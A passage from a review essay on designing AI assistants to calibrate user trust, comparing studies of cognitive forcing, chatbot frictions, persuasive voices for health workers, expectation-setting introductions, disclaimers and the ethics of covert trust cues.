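| I found this task difficult | 3.66 | 2.86 | 2.84 |
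| The system was complex | 3.19 | 2.64 | 2.95 |

The only statistically significant difference between the two kinds of AI help was in complexity. People also preferred an AI that made them think first to having no AI.

Buçinca and colleagues nevertheless describe a trade-off, because people who gave higher ratings for trust and preference tended to do worse when the AI was wrong. That correlation doesn't show that the designs caused the lower ratings. Someone who catches the AI making a mistake has good reason to rate it lower with any design.

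The drawback was clearest among people who enjoy demanding mental work, a trait psychologists call need for cognition. In the half of the sample that scored higher on this trait, thinking first cut reliance on the wrong ingredient from 77% to 57%, but it also lowered the wish to use the system frequently from 3.75 to 3.44 and trust from 3.89 to 3.56. In the other half, over-reliance fell from 50% to 37%, a drop that could be due to chance, and neither rating changed significantly. The people who benefited most may therefore have been the least pleased, although Buçinca and colleagues analysed the two halves separately and didn't test whether they differed.

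Stronger obstacles are more clearly unpopular. In *Probing How Users Interact with Turn-Level Design Frictions for AI Chatbots*, Chen and Gero (2026) had 24 people write eight short paragraphs: one alone, one with an ordinary chatbot and six with chatbots that made them work harder. One of these required prompts of at least 20 words and limited its replies to about half the length of the prompt. Another showed its reply for only 15 seconds at a time, and a third answered only with questions.

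All six designs increased effort and frustration compared with the ordinary chatbot. On average, writing with them also took longer than writing without AI, which removes one of the main reasons to use a chatbot. But people felt more ownership of their writing, with average ratings 1 to 2.25 points higher than the ordinary chatbot's 2 out of 5. Most of the designs also helped people remember what they had written.

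People's frustration depended on what the obstacle required. The long-prompt rule annoyed them most, and one participant objected to having to "supply 100 words to get back 50 words". Having to draft an answer before seeing the chatbot's answer raised frustration less than a third as much. Some people got around the rules. One padded prompts with strings of repeated letters, and another pasted in the chatbot's earlier replies. Obstacles that people evade like this take up their time without making them think. Chen and Gero didn't measure whether people accepted wrong answers, so the obstacles may or may not have improved reliance.

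Some people welcome a prompt to think. In *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans* (2026), 214 people reviewed an AI's plans and drafts for five writing tasks, three of which contained a planted error. One group had to work out what the AI had assumed at some step of its plan. A second considered what would happen if the most important step failed, a third did both, and a fourth did neither.

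The assumptions group accepted the fewest flawed drafts, significantly fewer than the what-if group but not significantly fewer than the group with no prompt. Overall workload didn't differ significantly among the four groups. In separate interviews, 12 people tried the assumptions prompt, the what-if prompt and no prompt. Six preferred the assumptions prompt, four preferred the what-if prompt, and one preferred no prompt. Talking to a researcher may have made them more favourable to the prompts than they would be at work.

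One of the paper's analyses contradicts this result. It adjusts for differences between people and tasks, and ranks the assumptions group last for accuracy, although that group came first in the raw figures. It also shows errors as easier to judge on flawed plans than on sound ones, which is the reverse of the raw figures. Both reversals would make sense if the statistical model had predicted wrong answers instead of right ones, but the paper doesn't mention this possibility.

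### The voice that health workers preferred

Wadhwa and colleagues found a sharper conflict in their experiment with community health workers in Rajasthan. The formal voice greatly reduced acceptance of wrong advice, but it was also the least popular.

Each of the 61 workers saw mock-ups of four chatbots in two pairs and chose one from each pair. One chatbot used a neutral voice, one used the health department's voice, one described what most local health workers did, and one told a story about a colleague. The ranges below cover routine and contested questions.

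| Voice | Times preferred (out of 61) | Right advice followed | Wrong advice followed |
|---|---|---|---|
| A colleague's story | 53 | 75–94% | 90–100% |
| What most colleagues do | 36 | 71–87% | 57–80% |
| Neutral | 22 | 82–86% | 53–56% |
| Health department | 11 | 89–91% | 7–9% |

The more often workers preferred a voice, the more of its wrong advice they followed. The percentages are based on few answers, but the gap between the most and least popular voices is very large.

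Interviews suggest the story was attractive because workers often turn to colleagues first, so the chatbot resembled a source they already trusted. They also suggest the story was risky, since one worker accepted wrong advice about a missed vaccine when the chatbot attributed it to a colleague. She assumed it was an update she hadn't heard about.

The same familiarity could make people more willing to ask for help. One worker had stopped asking her supervisor about mistakes after he scolded her in front of 15 colleagues for a typing error. Another said she could ask the friendly chatbot about menstruation or family planning without feeling judged. By contrast, one worker said the official voice seemed to be "checking me instead of helping me".

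Lowering trust may do harm that acceptance rates don't capture. If a chatbot is right nine times in ten, a worker who stops asking it questions loses nine right answers for every wrong one she avoids, unless she can get answers elsewhere. Wadhwa and colleagues didn't measure this loss because the workers in their study never used a working chatbot.

Wadhwa and colleagues suggest combining the voices, so that a colleague's story also cites the official guideline. They also suggest switching to the official voice when a conversation turns to doses or referrals. They haven't tested either idea.

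### Promising less

A pause makes a system slower to use. A warning given beforehand changes only what people expect from the system, which could increase their satisfaction. According to the expectation confirmation model, used in marketing research, satisfaction depends on the gap between what people expected and what they experienced. An assistant that is right 50% of the time will disappoint someone who expected 75%, but a warning that lowered the expectation to 50% would remove that reason for disappointment.

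Kocielnik, Amershi and Bennett (2019), in *Will You Accept an Imperfect AI?*, tested this with an assistant that highlighted meeting requests in emails. After finding that people expected it to be about 75% accurate, they set its accuracy at 50%. They tried three introductions: a gauge showing the true accuracy, an explanation with examples, and a slider that controlled how readily the assistant flagged a request.

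In a first experiment, the gauge lowered people's expectations, but they still overestimated the assistant's accuracy. Those who had seen the gauge estimated about 68%, compared with 79% among those who hadn't.

In a second experiment, people used the assistant to handle 20 emails, then rated whether they would use and recommend it and whether they found it helpful, productive and not annoying. Their combined acceptance score averaged 5.40 out of 7 with one of the three introductions and 5.25 without one. The difference wasn't significant, but the introductions are unlikely to have lowered acceptance by more than about 0.2 points. However, the 5.40 average combines all three introductions, and only the gauge directly showed the assistant's low accuracy.

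Kocielnik and colleagues report a significant gain only for a version of the assistant that raised few false alarms but missed many requests. Because the gain appeared only after they split the results, it is weaker evidence than an overall gain would have been.

The type of mistake affected acceptance more than the introduction did. Acceptance averaged 5.12 for the version that missed requests and 5.65 for the one that raised false alarms, although both were right half the time. The researchers suggest that people found it easier to ignore a false alarm than to schedule a missed meeting by hand. Designers may therefore satisfy users more by making errors easier to fix than by rewording a warning.

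Lower expectations can also discourage people from trying an AI system. In *Conceptual Metaphors Impact Perceptions of Human-AI Collaboration*, Khadpe, Krishna and colleagues (2020) asked people to plan a trip with what they thought was a chatbot but was really a trained human. Some read that the bot was modelled on a toddler or an inexperienced teenager, and others that it was modelled on a trained professional or a shrewd travel executive.

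After the conversation, willingness to keep using the service averaged 4.25 out of 5 with descriptions that suggested less competence and 3.42 with those that suggested more. But when 80 other people read only the descriptions, their willingness to try the system averaged 1.50 for the less competent descriptions and 2.95 for the more competent ones. A modest description may therefore help to keep users, but it could also mean that fewer people try the system.

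A follow-up experiment compared five descriptions of an AI, ranging from a toddler to a trained professional. Intention to continue averaged 4.42 for the toddler description, 3.55 for a young student and 3.35 for the trained professional. Only the toddler description scored significantly higher than any of the others, so moderately modest descriptions brought little measurable benefit.

The supposed chatbot performed as well as a human, so calling it a toddler understated its ability and created under-trust, and people were then pleasantly surprised. An accurate warning about a poor system would prevent disappointment but offer no such surprise, so these results don't show that honest warnings please people. Khadpe and colleagues also didn't measure whether people with low expectations rejected good advice.

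Friendliness worked differently from competence. People were more willing to try a chatbot described as warm, and more willing to cooperate with it (4.23, against 3.85 for one described as cold). Khadpe and colleagues suggest attracting people with a warm and competent description, then lowering their expectations early in the conversation, perhaps by having the chatbot mention that it is still learning. But warmth may also make people's reliance worse, since the friendliest voice in the health-worker experiment led people to accept wrong advice most often.

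In these experiments, lowering trust seems to have hurt satisfaction and adoption more through extra work than through lower expectations. People showed the clearest dislike when obstacles slowed them down, while introductions that prepared them for mistakes caused no clear loss of acceptance among those who went on to use the assistant. The health department's voice is an exception, since it was unpopular even though it required no extra work.

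### What a single session can't show

None of these six studies followed people beyond one session, so none measured continued use.

| Study | Typical session | Liking | Stated trust | Intention to use |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Buçinca and colleagues | 15 minutes | Difficulty and complexity | Yes | Wish to use it frequently |
| Chen and Gero | 1 hour | Effort and frustration | No | No |
| *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions* | 1 hour | Workload and preferred prompt | Confidence in the AI's plan and draft | Prompt wanted in everyday tools |
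| Wadhwa and colleagues | 55 minutes | Preferred chatbot | No, only decisions to follow advice | No |
| Kocielnik and colleagues | 11 minutes | Satisfaction | No, only perceived accuracy | Part of the acceptance score |
| Khadpe and colleagues | 15 minutes | Ease of use | No | Before use or after it |

Short sessions can overstate or understate long-term effects. Users may tolerate a ten-second wait at first but not after a thousand uses, or they may get used to it. The benefits of a modest introduction may fade as users learn how good the system is, although Khadpe and colleagues cite research in which initial expectations still affected people's opinions weeks later.

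Khadpe and colleagues also looked back at the public descriptions of five real chatbots. All five descriptions suggested high competence, including those of Xiaoice, which attracted millions of users, and Tay, which Microsoft withdrew. Tay's description was much less warm. But the chatbots differed in many other ways, so their histories can't show how much the descriptions contributed to their success or failure.

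People also keep using systems they don't fully trust. Marai, Baaden and colleagues (2026) argue in *Healthy skepticism in AI* that people adopt AI mainly because it does something they need and works reasonably well. They give the example of spam filters. Users put up with a filter's mistakes because they can deal with them, and change provider only when the failures become too annoying.

Their evidence is informal and comes mostly from their own projects. Several organisations wanted one of their image-analysis tools months before the team had finished validating it. The co-developers of a medical prediction tool liked its gallery of similar patients, which showed how the model worked, but wider audiences ignored it. If this pattern is general, a brief, honest warning is unlikely to drive many people away from a useful product, though they may not take much notice of it.

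A direct test would randomly show a warning to some users of a working product and count how many in each group were still using it three months later. To have an 80% chance of detecting a fall in continued use from 40% to 38%, the test would need about 9,300 people per group. A large company could manage that more easily than most academic researchers. The test should also record how good users' decisions are, because a warning does no harm if it drives away only people the AI was misleading.

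### Why companies might choose weak warnings

A company weighs these outcomes differently from its users. If it earns money from subscriptions or advertising, it loses income whenever someone leaves, while users or the people they serve suffer much of the harm from accepting a wrong answer. The company may therefore reject a warning that would be worthwhile for users. The results of Khadpe and colleagues also suggest that a company can attract more people by making its AI sound highly competent.

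A fixed disclaimer fits these incentives because it costs almost nothing to add, barely interrupts users and may offer some legal protection even if they ignore it.

Marai and colleagues, citing a 2026 report, write that a German court held Google directly liable for false statements in its AI Overviews, the AI-written summaries in its search results. The court rejected the defence that users already knew not to trust AI-generated information blindly, finding that readers had no indication that the content was unreliable.

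The public's general awareness that AI makes mistakes was therefore not enough to excuse Google. As Marai and colleagues describe it, the ruling doesn't settle whether a clear warning beside the false statement would have excused it. If other courts take the same view, companies will have more reason to mark doubtful answers individually or withhold them. They could also attach the same warning to every answer, which would be cheaper but less useful.

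### Steering trust openly

Some of the cues in these experiments depended on deception. In the waiting condition, Buçinca and colleagues displayed a message that the AI was processing the image, although they had prepared its answers in advance. Wadhwa and colleagues invented the coworkers' stories and the health department's messages. They told participants so at the end of each session, and Khadpe and colleagues told theirs that the chatbot had been a person. Users of commercial products rarely get such a debriefing.

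Kocielnik and colleagues raised ethical concerns about using deception to set expectations. They also expected the deception to work less well with continued use, because people would discover how the system really performed.

A cue can steer people covertly even when every word of it is true. In *Adjust for Trust*, Srinivasan and Thomason's software gave reasons against its own advice when a user's trust seemed too high. A user who doesn't know this might think the AI's answer was uncertain, when the software was responding to the user's apparent trust. The method in *From Text to Trust* raises a similar problem because it chooses which analysis to show based on the decision it is steering the person towards.

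Telling users about such cues lets them correct the software when it misjudges their trust. For example, a doctor may accept an AI's suggestions quickly because a colleague will check them later, and software could easily mistake this for over-trust. Telling users also reduces the loss of trust if they later find out how the cue works. Someone who discovers that a delay was staged may start to doubt the system's genuine warnings too. Similarly, people who learned that an AI's confidence scores were unreliable seemed to lose trust in its predictions.

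The main objection to disclosure is that it could weaken the cue or mislead users in a new way. If users learn that counterarguments appear when they seem too trusting, they may take the absence of one as a sign that the answer is safe, when the software may only have classified their trust as moderate. None of the six studies compared an openly explained cue with a hidden one, so they can't show how much disclosure would weaken a cue.

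Designers can reduce this risk by explaining what triggered the cue. A message could read, "You have accepted the last ten answers unchanged, so here is a reason to check this one." This tells the user that their own behaviour prompted the message and gives them something specific to examine.

A cue that would stop working if users understood it probably depends on misleading them. Designers can often replace it with an honest version. They could ask people to use a 30-second delay to form their own answer, instead of pretending that the AI needs the time. In a health chatbot, they could quote a real colleague, with her permission, instead of inventing one.

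Being open about the cue doesn't require letting everyone switch it off. Someone using AI to plan a holiday can reasonably turn off warnings, since a mistake would mostly affect them. A hospital might keep a pause compulsory because a mistake would harm patients, but it should still tell doctors why the pause is there.
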